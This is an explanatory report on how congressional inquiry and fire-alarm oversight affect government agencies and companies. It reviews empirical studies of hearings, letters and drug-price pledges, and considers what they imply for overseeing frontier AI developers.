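# How effective legislative inquiry and fire-alarm oversight are at shaping AI company behaviour

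## What are legislative inquiry and fire-alarm oversight?

Legislative inquiry is the process by which legislators gather facts from government agencies, companies and private citizens to write new laws or check how existing ones operate. They do this through letters, private meetings, public hearings and sometimes legal orders. Fire-alarm oversight is one way of deciding where to look, in which legislators wait for someone else to report a problem and then respond.

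Legislative inquiry and fire-alarm oversight matter for AI because companies know more about their models than legislators do. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) knows what its models did in safety tests and which objections its engineers raised before a release. A senator who worries that such a model could help someone build a weapon has to rely on what the company has published and what journalists and former employees have disclosed. When the senator asks for more, the company writes the answer, and few outsiders can check it.

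### Principals, agents and alarms

Political scientists use terms from economics to describe relationships of this kind. A principal sets a goal and an agent is meant to carry it out, but the agent usually knows more about its own conduct than the principal does. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) defines an agent as accountable when the principal can make the agent answer for its actions under a system of rewards and sanctions. Accountability can fail because the principal never learns what the agent did, or because the principal learns it but has no means of rewarding or punishing the agent.

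In the classic application, Congress is the principal and a federal agency is the agent. By the 1970s, a number of scholars had concluded that Congress oversaw agencies badly because its members spent little time reviewing them systematically. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that Congress preferred another kind of oversight, which the critics had mistaken for neglect. They called systematic review "police patrols", in which Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative to catch and discourage violations of its goals. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members and committees, gives the annual budget hearings as an example.

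In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules, procedures and informal practices that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of departing from what Congress wanted, and seek a remedy. The Congressional Research Service gives the 2014 veterans' hospitals scandal as an example. CNN and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported long waits for care and the deaths of veterans on waiting lists. Members of both parties then opened investigations, and Congress passed a law that year to address the main findings.

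Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. With alarms, other people do the monitoring at their own expense, while a patrol takes hours that a member could spend on legislation, fundraising or constituents' problems. A complaint also points to a particular decision and a particular injured party. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, an anonymous set of graduate students' notes on the article, says this helps because Congress often states its goals too vaguely for anyone to spot a violation without a complaint. Committees and their chairs can also use their response to an alarm to look good to interest groups and constituents, as MacDonald and McGrath (2016) observe. Finally, agency officials who expect an alarm may behave well enough to avoid one.

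The argument explains why Congress can wait for an alarm, but it does not establish that legislators will respond to one. Hall and Miler (2008) note that researchers know far more about the procedures that let aggrieved groups complain than about what individual legislators then decide to do. Alarms are also not always believable, since the people who raise them have interests of their own.

The number of potential responders is also a problem, because a second investigation adds less than the first. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two legislative principals who share one agent. Both can see what a project cost, but not how much of that cost the agent could have avoided. Each can pay a fixed price for an audit that uncovers the truth with probability π, and whatever one learns, the other learns too. If both audit, the chance that at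 least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − π)², so the second audit adds only π(1 − π). It raises the chance of discovery from 50 to 75 per cent if π is 0.5, and from 90 to 99 per cent if π is 0.9.

Whichever principal orders that second audit pays for all of it, while both benefit. At some prices, each will therefore leave the work to the other, even though together they would gain from doing more. This can happen even when their goals don't conflict. The model also allows for a private reward that encourages auditing, such as the publicity a legislator gains by crusading against waste. Both effects plausibly apply to AI, since committees on commerce, science, the judiciary and homeland security can all claim some part of it. Each committee can leave the tedious work to another while still having a reason to want the televised hearing.

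### From agencies to companies

This body of theory concerns agencies, over which Congress has several kinds of leverage. Congress creates agencies and can abolish them, it funds them, and the Senate confirms many of their leaders. An AI company doesn't depend on Congress for its existence, and its money comes from investors and customers, though federal contracts may give Congress partial leverage at most. The Congressional Research Service considers the lessons of its manual generally applicable to private companies as well. The techniques do carry over, because a committee can write to a company or call its chief executive much as it would an agency head, but Congress has less leverage to back up those requests.

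Calling an AI company an "agent" of Congress also stretches the word. An agency that ignores a statute has departed from a goal Congress set, but a company that quietly drops a voluntary safety commitment may have broken no law, so a complaint against it has to rest on its own promises or on public expectations. McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind complaint channels that Congress had deliberately built, whereas alarms about AI companies often come from journalists or from whistleblowers, who are current or former insiders reporting wrongdoing or danger.

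Two of the pressures that oversight puts on agencies also apply to companies: embarrassment and the prospect of legislation. Gailmard notes that administrators work hard to avoid being humiliated before a committee, partly because it makes their staff harder to manage and damages their dealings with other organisations. An executive who has to recruit scarce engineers and reassure business customers could well feel the same. The prospect of legislation influences a company only if it is a credible threat, meaning that the company believes the sanction will follow.

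### The tools, from a letter to contempt

Congress's means of inquiry differ greatly in legal force. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest, following the Congressional Research Service. A committee's "ranking member" is its senior member from the minority party.

| Tool | Who may use it | What follows if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual member's letter | Any senator or representative | No legal penalty |
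| Chair's letter | The chair of a committee or subcommittee | No legal penalty, but a subpoena may follow |
| Briefing | Members or committee staff, by agreement with the company | No legal penalty, but a subpoena may follow if a committee asked |
| Hearing | A committee or subcommittee | No legal penalty for declining an invitation; a subpoena can compel attendance |
| Subpoena | A committee or subcommittee; most House chairs can act alone, while nearly all Senate chairs need the ranking member's consent or a committee vote | Contempt proceedings or a civil lawsuit |
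| Contempt | The full House or Senate, normally on a committee's report | Prosecution, with a fine and up to a year in prison on conviction |

Individual members of Congress can investigate any subject and send oversight letters, but they cannot compel anyone to answer. A federal statute gives any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five members of its Senate counterpart, a right to request information, but only from executive agencies. Senators also have some indirect power because they can delay business on the floor.

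A chair's letter has no more legal force in itself, but the chair has more power to follow it up. Committees generally prefer voluntary cooperation, which is quicker, and many recipients comply at least in part. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), however, the Supreme Court observed that mere requests often fail and that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete".

Much of the substantive exchange between a company and committee staff happens in private calls and briefings. The Congressional Research Service describes such informal tools as the predominant part of congressional investigations. They can help the committee, but they give outsiders almost no way to judge the result, because a private briefing need not leave a public record.

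At a hearing, members take turns questioning witnesses, who are often under oath, for a fixed number of minutes each. A witness has no right to cross-examine others or to present evidence. House committees can take testimony with two members present, and Senate rules allow a committee to do so with one. Staff can send technical questions in advance, which makes it harder for a witness to plead ignorance or answer vaguely. A deposition may work better for a complicated subject, because committee lawyers question the witness in private and under oath, without a five-minute limit. In the Congress that began in January 2025, the House gave every standing committee except the Committee on Rules the power to take depositions.

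A subpoena is a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. Its recipient generally cannot ask a court to strike it down in advance. To challenge it, a company must first refuse to comply, risk contempt or a lawsuit, and raise its objections then. If a committee demands a company's records from a third party such as a bank, however, the company may sue to block the handover. Garvey (2021) told a House subcommittee that without some means of enforcement, a subpoena would become "a formalized request".

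Congress has two main ways to enforce a subpoena, and both depend on another branch of government. Wilful refusal to comply is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a conviction punishes the witness without necessarily producing the documents. In a civil suit, a judge can order the recipient to comply, and further defiance is then contempt of court. A statute expressly allows the Senate to bring such suits, and the Senate approved one against the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital company, during the 2023–24 Congress. The House has no equivalent statute, though courts have heard its cases. Each chamber can also arrest a defiant witness itself, but neither appears to have used this power since the 1930s.

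Legislators can lose the political will to enforce a subpoena before any of this begins. In 1971 a House subcommittee subpoenaed unused footage from *The Selling of the Pentagon*, a CBS documentary, to see whether the editing had been deceptive. Frank Stanton, the network's president, refused on free-speech grounds. The subcommittee voted unanimously for contempt and the full committee backed it by 25 to 13, but the House sent the matter back to committee after members objected that punishing Stanton would inhibit the press.

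### False answers and legal limits

Lying to Congress can be a crime even without an oath. Perjury covers wilful falsehoods on a material matter by a sworn witness, if enough committee members are present. A broader statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, covers wilfully false unsworn statements and carries a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years in prison. It applies to investigations or reviews under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress. That clearly includes a false reply to a chair's letter in a committee investigation, but may not include a false reply to a senator writing alone. Corruptly withholding or destroying documents to impede a committee's inquiry is a separate offence. None of these laws covers a boilerplate reply made up of general assurances or already public material, because every sentence in it may be true.

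The courts loosely restrict what Congress may demand. A compulsory inquiry must serve a legislative purpose, meaning that it must concern something on which Congress could legislate. In *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1880), a case about a failed property investment pool, the Supreme Court held that Congress had no general power to look into citizens' private affairs. It later disowned much of that reasoning. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court called the investigative power broad and said that it covered inquiries into laws Congress might need, but ruled out exposure for its own sake and investigations meant only to punish.

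In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court called for closer scrutiny of congressional subpoenas for a president's personal financial records. The Congressional Research Service reads that stricter test as tailored to presidents, so an AI company could not expect to rely on it. The Court also repeated that Congress may not use a subpoena to enforce the law or to try someone for wrongdoing. It added in passing that recipients have long been "understood" to keep common-law privileges, such as the confidentiality of legal advice. Committees have traditionally decided for themselves whether to accept that privilege, and the Court's remark does not settle the disagreement.

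These limits give an AI developer few grounds to refuse outright, because a legislature could plainly legislate on how companies test dangerous models. A committee must keep to its own jurisdiction and rules, and executives can decline to give testimony that might incriminate them personally, but the corporation itself has no such right.

British parliamentary committees have similar but weaker powers than Congress, whose framers assumed it would investigate on the model of the House of Commons, according to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016). Select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that scrutinise government departments, can send for "persons, papers and records", and they can summon a company director in Britain who turns down an invitation. If the director still refuses, the committee can only report the matter to the full House, which may declare a contempt. The House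 last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880. When Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, refused to give evidence to an inquiry into disinformation, the House admonished him in 2019 but took no further action. Committees cannot in practice enforce a summons abroad, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook declined to appear before the same inquiry. Most of the leading AI companies are also headquartered in the United States.

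### Four results, and the problem of what caused them

Whether an inquiry worked depends on what its author wanted. *Keeping Tabs on the Executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023) bases its definition of oversight partly on conversations with legislative and executive staff, which suggested that oversight serves both to gather information and to help legislators claim credit and take positions. A senator can get a good headline out of a letter that the company never answers, so an inquiry's effect on the company has to be judged separately.

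The simplest result of an inquiry is a reply, judged by whether the company answered and whether it addressed the questions asked. A boilerplate answer counts only as a reply. New information is a stricter test, requiring a specific, checkable fact that was not public before the inquiry, such as the date of a test or the number of staff assigned to a task. Changed conduct means that the company did something differently, such as altering a product or releasing former employees from a gagging clause. A promise to do so does not count until the company keeps it. New law means an enacted statute, not just an introduced bill. These results can occur separately and in any order. For example, a company may withdraw a product feature within days but never answer the letter about it.

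Changed conduct is the hardest of them to credit to an inquiry, because whatever alarms legislators usually prompts others to act too. In the veterans' case, journalists and the inspector general were at work before Congress responded, and any improvement in the hospitals may owe as much to them. A newspaper report about an AI product can likewise lead to a senator's letter, a lawsuit and a regulator's questions within weeks. If the company then changes the product, the senator, the plaintiffs and the regulator can each claim credit. Legislators also tend to write when a matter is already in the news, which is when a company is most likely to act anyway. Simply counting the changes that follow letters will therefore overstate the letters' effect.

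Records of letters and replies can also understate the effect of oversight. If executives behave more carefully because they expect to face questions some day, oversight has had an effect that those records won't show, even if no inquiry ever takes place.

Timing and detail can help show whether an inquiry caused a change. In the 1990s the White House handed over disputed papers about its travel office on the day the House was due to vote on holding the president's counsel in contempt, which makes the threatened vote a strong explanation. If a company tightens its safety policy in general terms four months after receiving a letter, that is much weaker evidence, particularly if a lawsuit sought the same change. If a rival that received no letter made the same change in the same month, the letter probably did not cause it.

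## Do hearings and letters change what government agencies do?

Hearings probably improve the conduct of government agencies slightly. Two large studies measure the effect directly, but both concern bodies over which Congress has far more power than over an AI company. There is less evidence on letters, but it suggests that a letter can work when it asks an official to reverse a particular decision.

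A case from car safety shows how hard it is to tell whether a hearing changed what an agency did. In 2000, after failed Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to set up, by mid-2002, a system for collecting manufacturers' data on accident claims. The agency fell behind schedule. Members of a House subcommittee criticised its administrator at a hearing in February 2002, and nine months later the agency had completed the first phase of the system.

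Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, compares this success with the data system to three other complaints an inspector general had made about the same agency a month before the hearing. One concerned an overdue rule on tyre-pressure warnings. Members raised that too, but a court threw out the rule the agency issued, and the agency still had not replaced it in September 2004. The inspector also wanted the agency's analysts to check one another's decisions on recalls. No member mentioned this, but the agency did it anyway. Members also ignored the third complaint, about cost overruns, and the overruns continued. The hearing could therefore look decisive or useless depending on which complaint one examined.

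### Fewer repeat failures

Feinstein compiled 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from 1991 to 2012 that could plausibly have led to a hearing, and called them "infractions". They ranged from a badly managed building project to lax investigation of mining deaths. About 80 per cent came from the reports of inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, and most of the rest came from editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

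Feinstein sorted the infractions by agency and into 42 subjects. He counted an infraction as having had a hearing if a committee held one on the same agency and subject within twelve months. He counted it as having recurred if the same agency and subject reappeared in his sources 13 to 24 months after the first mention.

Committees choose their subjects, and some problems are easier to fix than others, so he matched each of the 5,202 infractions that had a hearing with a similar one that had none. Both infractions in a pair had to concern the same subject and date from the same two-year Congress. He then looked for the closest match on nine other factors, including the political distance between the agency, the committee and Congress, whether the agency was mainly a regulator, and how often the two newspapers had criticised it.

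Infractions without a hearing had a 40.9 per cent chance of recurring, against 33.3 per cent for those with one. Feinstein's main finding, an 18.5 per cent reduction, expresses this difference in relative terms. In absolute terms, it is about eight fewer recurrences for every hundred infractions that had a hearing. Hearings seemed to help more with problems that his sources had mentioned only once in a year, for which the chance of recurrence fell from 33 to 25 per cent.

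Recurrence is a rough measure of conduct. A subject may disappear from an inspector's reports because the agency dealt with it or because the inspector moved on. With only 42 categories, a second infraction in the same category may also be a different fault from the first. Both problems add noise, but neither obviously makes the infractions that had hearings look less likely to recur.

The result is also weaker for the most politically contentious subjects, such as new regulations, the conduct of senior appointees and whether an agency was too harsh or too lenient with an industry. When Feinstein analysed these subjects separately, the estimated reduction was 14.6 per cent, but the margin of error included zero. Most of his evidence therefore comes from routine matters like procurement and financial management, where few members of Congress would defend the agency's failure.

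### Why the threat of a law might matter

Committees hold hearings, but they have limited power to punish an agency by themselves. Narrowing its mandate or removing some of its discretion takes an act of Congress. Feinstein treats this division of labour as the key to when oversight happens, and he sets it out as a game with up to three moves:

1. The committee decides whether to hold a hearing or ignore the infraction.
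2. If there is a hearing, the agency decides whether to comply with the committee's demands.
3. If the agency refuses, the committee either introduces legislation to punish it or backs down.

A committee's threat to seek legislation is credible only when the committee and the full chamber want roughly the same thing. The committee will back down if it dislikes the law that Congress would probably pass, and an agency that expects this has little reason to comply. A committee whose views are far from the chamber's may even ignore an infraction, because a hearing could draw Congress's attention to a subject the committee would prefer to keep quiet.

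Feinstein's data fit this account of when committees act. A hearing was 10.6 per cent more likely when a committee was at the 75th percentile of political closeness to its chamber than when it was at the 25th. Hearings were also more likely when the agency's politics differed from those of Congress, which is when a new law would hurt the agency most.

That evidence does not show why agencies respond after a hearing, and Feinstein calls himself "agnostic" on the question. Officials may fear legislation or dislike public criticism. He also suggests that junior officials might alert Congress to a problem, win promotion after the hearing and then make the changes themselves.

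### A slow fall in improper payments

*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) studies a single persistent failing, improper payments. These are payments that an agency should not have made under the applicable rules, or that it made in the wrong amount. Examples include unemployment benefit paid to a fraudster and a public health insurance payment for a powered wheelchair without adequate prior authorisation. Improper payments totalled $247 billion in fiscal year 2022.

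Improper payments as a share of all payments is a useful measure because researchers can compare it between agencies and over time, which is rare for government work. Members of both parties also want the rate to fall, so an agency that fails to reduce it can't blame contradictory instructions from Congress.

Ban and Hill gathered rates for fiscal years 2000 to 2021 from agencies' financial reports and a government website. They then identified the agencies whose officials had testified at hearings on improper payments, and compared how rates moved at those agencies with how they moved elsewhere. In simplified form, their model is:

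improper payment rate = agency effect + year effect + β × (hearing this year) + γ × (years since last hearing) + error

The agency effect removes lasting differences between agencies. The Treasury, for example, has a very high rate because it struggles to verify claims for one large tax credit. The year effect removes anything that affected every agency at once, such as a recession or a new statute. That leaves β, the change in the rate in the year of a hearing, and γ, the change for each year after it.

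In the year of a hearing, the rate was about 0.6 percentage points higher, though this estimate is very uncertain. It then fell by about 0.1 points a year. Ban and Hill repeated the analysis for individual programmes within agencies and found a fall of about 0.17 points a year.

The initial rise may not mean that agencies got worse. Agencies estimate their rates by checking a sample of past payments, and Ban and Hill concluded from the hearing transcripts that officials had started looking harder for errors. An effective inquiry can make a problem seem to grow at first because the organisation under inquiry starts to count it properly.

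The later decline is small by the government's own standards. In 2016 the White House budget office described a 1 per cent reduction in one year, in the unemployment insurance programme, as a "success story". Ban and Hill compare their estimated effects with that reduction and find them between a tenth and a sixth as large. The comparison is demanding, because officials had picked out that programme for praise and a one-point fall is easier for a programme that starts with a high rate. The effect looks more substantial in dollars. The main federal highway programme made $697 million of improper payments in 2021, and Ban and Hill calculate that the typical effect of a hearing would reduce that by about $99 million.

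Congress held about 80 hearings on improper payments between fiscal years 2003 and 2021, but its members clearly didn't get the government-wide reduction they wanted. Among programmes that had to audit their payments, the mean improper payment rate was 4.0 per cent in 2005 and 5.9 per cent in 2021. The comparison is loose, because the set of programmes reporting changed over time and nobody knows what the rate would have been without the hearings.

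The size of the effect also depends on the model. The main version assumes that the rate falls by the same amount each year after a hearing. When Ban and Hill instead estimated a single before-and-after difference, the rate was 1.5 points lower in the years after a hearing, a large change given the mean of 5.9 per cent. A third method, which leaves agencies that have already had a hearing out of the comparison group, gave very imprecise estimates and no sign of a substantial effect. The direction of the main result is plausible, but the figure of 0.1 points is less certain than it looks.

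Ban and Hill also found no clear evidence that longer hearings or hearings with more agency witnesses worked better, although their estimates were again too imprecise to rule this out.

### Statutes did no better

The record on improper payments doesn't show that laws work better than hearings, though they should if hearings work through the threat of legislation. Congress passed five statutes on the subject, and presidents and the budget office added orders and guidance. The clearest improvement followed a presidential order in November 2009 and a statute in 2010, when the mean rate of improper payments fell from about 5 per cent to about 3.75 per cent over four years. Ban and Hill found no similar fall after the measures of 2013, 2014 and 2020.

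These measures are harder to evaluate than hearings because they applied to every agency at once, leaving no comparison group. They were also mild. Under the budget office's 2010 guidance, a high-priority programme that missed its targets two years in a row had to send the office's director a report. The laws mostly required agencies to measure, publish and recover improper payments. Feinstein's theory is about a different kind of sanction, so the evidence does not refute it.

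### Do the two studies conflict?

Feinstein concludes that oversight "can get results", while Ban and Hill see serious limits to it. Their estimates differ less than their conclusions do. Ban and Hill's fall of 0.1 to 0.17 points a year is about 2 to 3 per cent of the 2021 mean rate. If it continued steadily for five years, the total would be 8 to 14 per cent, not far below Feinstein's 18.5 per cent.

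The two outcome measures also differ. Feinstein records only whether a problem recurs, and an agency can sometimes prevent that with one small reform. The car safety agency had only eight analysts, so getting them to check one another's work took little effort. Improper payments depend on computer systems, contractors and dishonest claimants, so no single decision by an official will fix them. But if an agency cut its improper payments from 6 to 5 per cent, that would be a large improvement by Ban and Hill's measure, while Feinstein would record a recurrence if an inspector general criticised the agency again, as might well happen.

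The apparent effect of a hearing also depends on when it is measured. Feinstein looked for recurrences in the second year after an infraction. When Ban and Hill let the effect vary from year to year, agencies' rates were still higher in the year after a hearing than before it. They came down only in the second, third and fourth years, so someone who checked after one year would have concluded that the hearings had failed.

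A more serious worry for both studies is selection bias, since committees don't choose their targets at random. If they prefer agencies that were about to improve anyway, hearings will look more effective than they are. MacDonald and McGrath found that between 1946 and 2010, committees held a burst of hearings when one party gained control of both Congress and the presidency after a period of divided government. More detailed data for 1999 to 2011 showed that committees aimed these hearings at agencies whose politics were close to their own. New appointees at such agencies may already want to undo their predecessors' policies, so the agencies might have changed course without a hearing.

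Committees also target their opponents, which could bias the results the other way. McGrath's *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control* counted the days committees spent on oversight hearings between 1947 and 2006. When the president's opponents controlled a House committee, doubling its ideological distance from the president raised the expected hearing days from 25 to 39 a year. Hostile agencies are presumably the least willing to change, so a study that included many of them could make hearings look less effective than they are.

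Feinstein partly addresses this problem by pairing infractions from the same Congress with similar political alignments. The paired infractions may still differ in ways he didn't measure. He acknowledges that some infractions matter more to donors or are a particular legislator's pet cause, and his matching includes no direct measure of how easy a problem was to solve.

Ban and Hill deal better with one kind of bias. If committees called in agencies after an unusually bad year, rates would tend to fall afterwards by chance alone. But earlier changes in an agency's rate did not predict whether it would face a hearing. Committees also work from figures at least a year old, and the agency's procedures may have changed since then. The White House or an inspector general may still have been pressing the same agency at the same time as the committee. Both studies are therefore better evidence that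 hearings help than of how much they help.

### What letters can do

Lowande (2018), in *Who Polices the Administrative State?*, obtained the correspondence logs of 16 agencies and found that individual legislators carry out most oversight by contacting agencies directly rather than through hearings. The change from George W. Bush to Barack Obama altered the politics of many agencies, which let him test whether legislators write more to agencies they disagree with. He found that disagreement made a negligible difference, and that legislators wrote more when they sat on a relevant committee and had narrow district interests at stake.

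Letters played almost no part in the effort against improper payments, partly because waste in a national programme rarely hurts one district in particular. Ban and Hill examined 34,419 contacts between legislators and 11 agencies in fiscal years 2005 to 2014, and only 80 concerned payment problems. The 11 agencies did not include the Treasury or the Department of Health and Human Services, which account for much of the money paid improperly. The count also doesn't show whether letters would have worked if members had written more of them.

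The best evidence that hearings and letters can change what agencies do comes from the Department of Labor. *Legislators as Lobbyists* compares direct contacts from members of Congress with the department's decisions on trade and redistributive policies. The contacts influenced those decisions, and the department was more likely to reverse an earlier decision when legislators asked it to.

Such requests have advantages over many oversight letters, such as those that ask for internal safety records or a general change in priorities. The legislator names a particular decision, the department has the power to change it, and anyone can see afterwards whether it did. The department may also lose little by agreeing. Selection bias could be present here too, if legislators tend to take up cases in which the department had made a mistake.

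Letters are also much easier to produce than hearings, so their number is a poor guide to how seriously Congress is pursuing something. Reynolds and Maehr (2023) counted both in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*. In 2020, when the pandemic made it hard to meet, House committees held 45 per cent fewer oversight hearings than in 2019 and sent 44 per cent more oversight letters. Party politics also affected letters more than hearings. Democrats controlled the House from 2019 to 2022, but Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump as president in January 2021. Hearings to oversee the executive branch fell by about 20 per cent from 2019–20 to 2021–22, while letters fell by about two-thirds.

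Sustained oversight takes people who know the subject. Chambers controlled by the president's opponents hold more hearings on average, but Reynolds and Maehr report that this difference disappears for committees with few staff. McGrath found that committees held more hearings when their members had served on them longer. These findings concern how much oversight committees do. It is an open question whether better-staffed committees also get better results, though this seems likely for technical subjects, where a committee has to know what to ask for and recognise an incomplete answer.

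### Tone and morale

Committee staff generally believe hearings work by getting senior officials' attention. One committee's chief oversight counsel told Ban and Hill that "when we yell at the [agency], it actually does matter". A staff director on another committee said hearings help an agency's leaders decide what to prioritize.

Surveys of federal employees between 1999 and 2011 suggest that morale suffered at agencies that had faced hostile hearings, while friendly hearings could improve it. Publicly humiliating senior managers may discourage everyone below them, and staff may come to feel that their work is a partisan matter. Preparing for hearings also takes time, especially at an agency like the Department of Homeland Security, which more than 90 committees and subcommittees have had some authority to oversee.

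Committees need not avoid hard questions, because even a demoralised agency might correct the fault that prompted the hearing. But researchers usually count only that correction. If experienced staff leave or become more cautious in other work, Feinstein's infraction data and the improper payment rate may not reflect it.

### Which pressures work on a company?

Congress can press an agency through its budget, its appointments, the statutes it operates under and public criticism. The first two hardly apply to a private company, which Congress neither funds nor staffs. Even federal contracts give Congress only indirect leverage, because the executive branch awards them.

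Congress has no say in who runs an AI company, so it also loses the advantage that MacDonald and McGrath describe. When an election puts sympathetic people in charge of an agency, the agency becomes more receptive to a committee's requests. A new president may change a company's political calculations but doesn't replace its management.

The threat of a statute carries over to AI companies, but it is less targeted. Congress can rewrite one agency's mandate, whereas an AI safety law would normally cover many companies, including ones that had done nothing wrong, and those companies can lobby against it together. By Feinstein's reasoning, a committee that wants strict rules will not frighten a company if its executives expect the full chamber to reject those rules or to pass something weaker that the industry would welcome.

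Publicity carries over best to private companies, but it works through different people. Kriner and Schickler (2016), whose findings Ban and Hill summarise, showed that congressional investigations can reduce a president's approval rating, giving the president a reason to make an agency change course. No elected official answers for a private company in this way, and the customers and staff whose opinions matter to it may care about different things from the committee.

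Companies also have different incentives from agencies. Ban and Hill see a hearing partly as a way to show officials, who have more duties than they can fully carry out, which ones legislators consider priorities. Those officials generally agreed that improper payments should fall, and had to decide how much effort to spend on reducing them. A company that Congress asks to delay a product or publish damaging test results may have strong commercial reasons to refuse, so a reminder that legislators care will achieve less.

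Finally, inspectors general kept checking the agencies after the hearings ended. They report regularly to Congress and the public, and since 2010 they have had to audit agencies' compliance with the improper payment rules every year. Their reports let Feinstein see whether a problem had come back, and the agencies knew that the inspectors would return. When an AI company assures a committee that it has fixed a problem, no inspector general has to report a year later on whether it did.

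## Do hearings and letters change what companies do?

Companies have sometimes changed their conduct while legislators were pressing them, but there is much less evidence on companies than on agencies. Feinstein compared thousands of pairs of agency failures. Nobody has assembled a similar collection for companies, and no study published since 2023 appears to measure how they respond to congressional letters or hearings. There are a few studies of single industries, some covering only a couple of dozen firms, and some counts of product changes at social media companies. In most of these cases, hearings were only part of the pressure, and the main part came from a possible law or a new regulation.

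### Drug prices and the threat of price controls

The most informative study, *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006), examines whether American drug companies held back price rises in the early 1990s to avoid regulation. Health care reform became a national issue around 1990, and drug prices were central to it. In the spring of 1993, leaks suggested that a White House task force under Hillary Clinton would propose price controls. By one measure, drug company shares lost more than 40 per cent of their value relative to the market over about a year. The plan that reached Congress in September 1993 left out price controls, but it would have given Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, more power to bargain for discounts. Support faded after October, and the legislation had failed by September 1994.

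Merck promised in 1990 to raise its prices no faster than inflation. No other major company joined it at first, but by March 1993 nine companies had made the pledge, and twelve more did so that year. The industry's trade association asked the Justice Department for an exemption from antitrust law so that it could enforce the pledge through independent audits and a policy for dealing with companies that broke it. The department refused on 1 October 1993.

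Ellison and Wolfram collected monthly list prices for 106 of the best-selling prescription drugs from 1989 to 1996, with a separate price for each strength and package size. Between April and October 1993, while the department was considering the request, companies changed 162 of these prices, raising 82 of them by almost exactly 4.2 per cent. No other six-month period had such a dense cluster, so the companies apparently coordinated without permission.

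The apparent limit of 4.2 per cent makes the companies' restraint look less impressive. They had promised to keep price increases within general inflation, which had not been above 4 per cent since July 1991. The only relevant figure Ellison and Wolfram could find that matched 4.2 per cent was the rise in drug producers' prices during 1992, which the trade association's president had quoted in a speech. A company could therefore stay within the limit while raising its prices as fast as the industry had the year before.

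To test whether politics explained the cluster, Ellison and Wolfram compared companies by how much they had to lose. Those that earned more of their revenue from drugs for older people were more exposed, because the government could influence those prices through Medicare. These companies were more likely to stop at 4.2 per cent in 1993, although the year before they had been more likely to exceed it. The link is statistically weak, since chance alone would produce a link this strong up to one time in ten. Companies whose patents had longer to run also had more to lose, but they were no more likely to coordinate. They increased their political donations more, however.

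The restraint also had less effect on what buyers paid than on list prices, which are public. Many buyers negotiate discounts that outsiders don't see. In separate data on the prices buyers paid for antibiotics, increases at the more exposed companies were more uniform than at other companies but did not cluster sharply at one figure. Ellison and Wolfram say the companies may have been mostly interested in "window dressing".

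After the threat passed, the most affected companies showed little sign of raising prices faster to recover the lost revenue, so the restraint seems to have lasted at least until the data end in 1996. It may also have had a drawback, because growth in the industry's research spending slowed during the debate, and lower prices can mean fewer new drugs later.

Less serious political attention seems to have achieved much less. *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, a 2001 version of Ellison and Wolfram's research, examines price trends from 1985 to 1996. During those years the press criticised drug prices, members of Congress proposed extending Medicare to prescription drugs, and a new law forced companies to give discounts to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Unlike the reform debate, none of this visibly affected the trend, and even the reform debate produced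 only small differences between more and less exposed companies.

### Cable companies' accounts

Key (1997), in *Political cost incentives for earnings management in the cable television industry*, studied a case in which Congress eventually regulated. Congress had largely deregulated cable prices in 1984. After customers complained about rising prices and poor service, the House voted in 1990 to regulate prices again, but opponents blocked a similar bill in the Senate. Key examined whether cable companies made their profits look smaller while Congress considered whether they charged too much.

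Managers can do this through accruals, which are accounting entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash payment. One example is the yearly charge for the ageing of equipment, which depends partly on how long managers expect the equipment to last. Key used a model to predict each company's normal accruals and treated the remainder as the managers' choice:

discretionary accruals = actual accruals − accruals predicted by the model

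A negative result means that a company reported less profit than its circumstances would suggest.

Key first presented this research in a dissertation on 23 companies, *The Theory of Political Costs and the Cable Television Industry*, written under an earlier surname (Galligan, 1995). Key found that discretionary accruals lowered reported profits while Congress was scrutinising the industry. The pattern was stronger among companies whose only business was cable, and tended to be stronger among companies with high prices, which had the most to fear from regulation. For the industry as a whole, however, the result was only marginally significant, and it was not even marginally significant when the model included deferred taxes.

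If the companies were trying to avoid regulation, they failed. In October 1992 Congress restored price regulation by overriding President George H. W. Bush's veto, the only one of his vetoes it overrode. The scrutiny ended in new law, but the change in conduct that Key detected did nothing for customers, because reporting lower profits doesn't reduce cable bills.

### Pre-emption

The drug companies' pledge is an example of pre-emption, in which a firm makes a modest voluntary change to weaken demand for a law. Ellison and Wolfram draw on an economic model of a monopolist facing possible regulation, and its logic can be simplified to one condition. A voluntary change pays if:

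cost of the change < (reduction in the probability of the law) × (cost of the law to the firm)

A company has more reason to change voluntarily when the threat of legislation is credible. Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million, and a voluntary change would reduce the chance of its passing from 50 to 20 per cent. The company gains if the change costs less than $30 million. If the law had only a 2 per cent chance of passing to begin with, the company would not spend more than $2 million even to rule it out completely.

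The condition is harder to meet in an industry with many firms, because each would prefer the others to make the sacrifice. More than 20 drug companies accounted for three-quarters of sales, which helps to explain why their trade association wanted an agreement it could enforce. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so they should find it easier to organise collective restraint. Antitrust law could still get in the way, as it did for the drug companies when the Federal Trade Commission later investigated their pledge as possible price-fixing.

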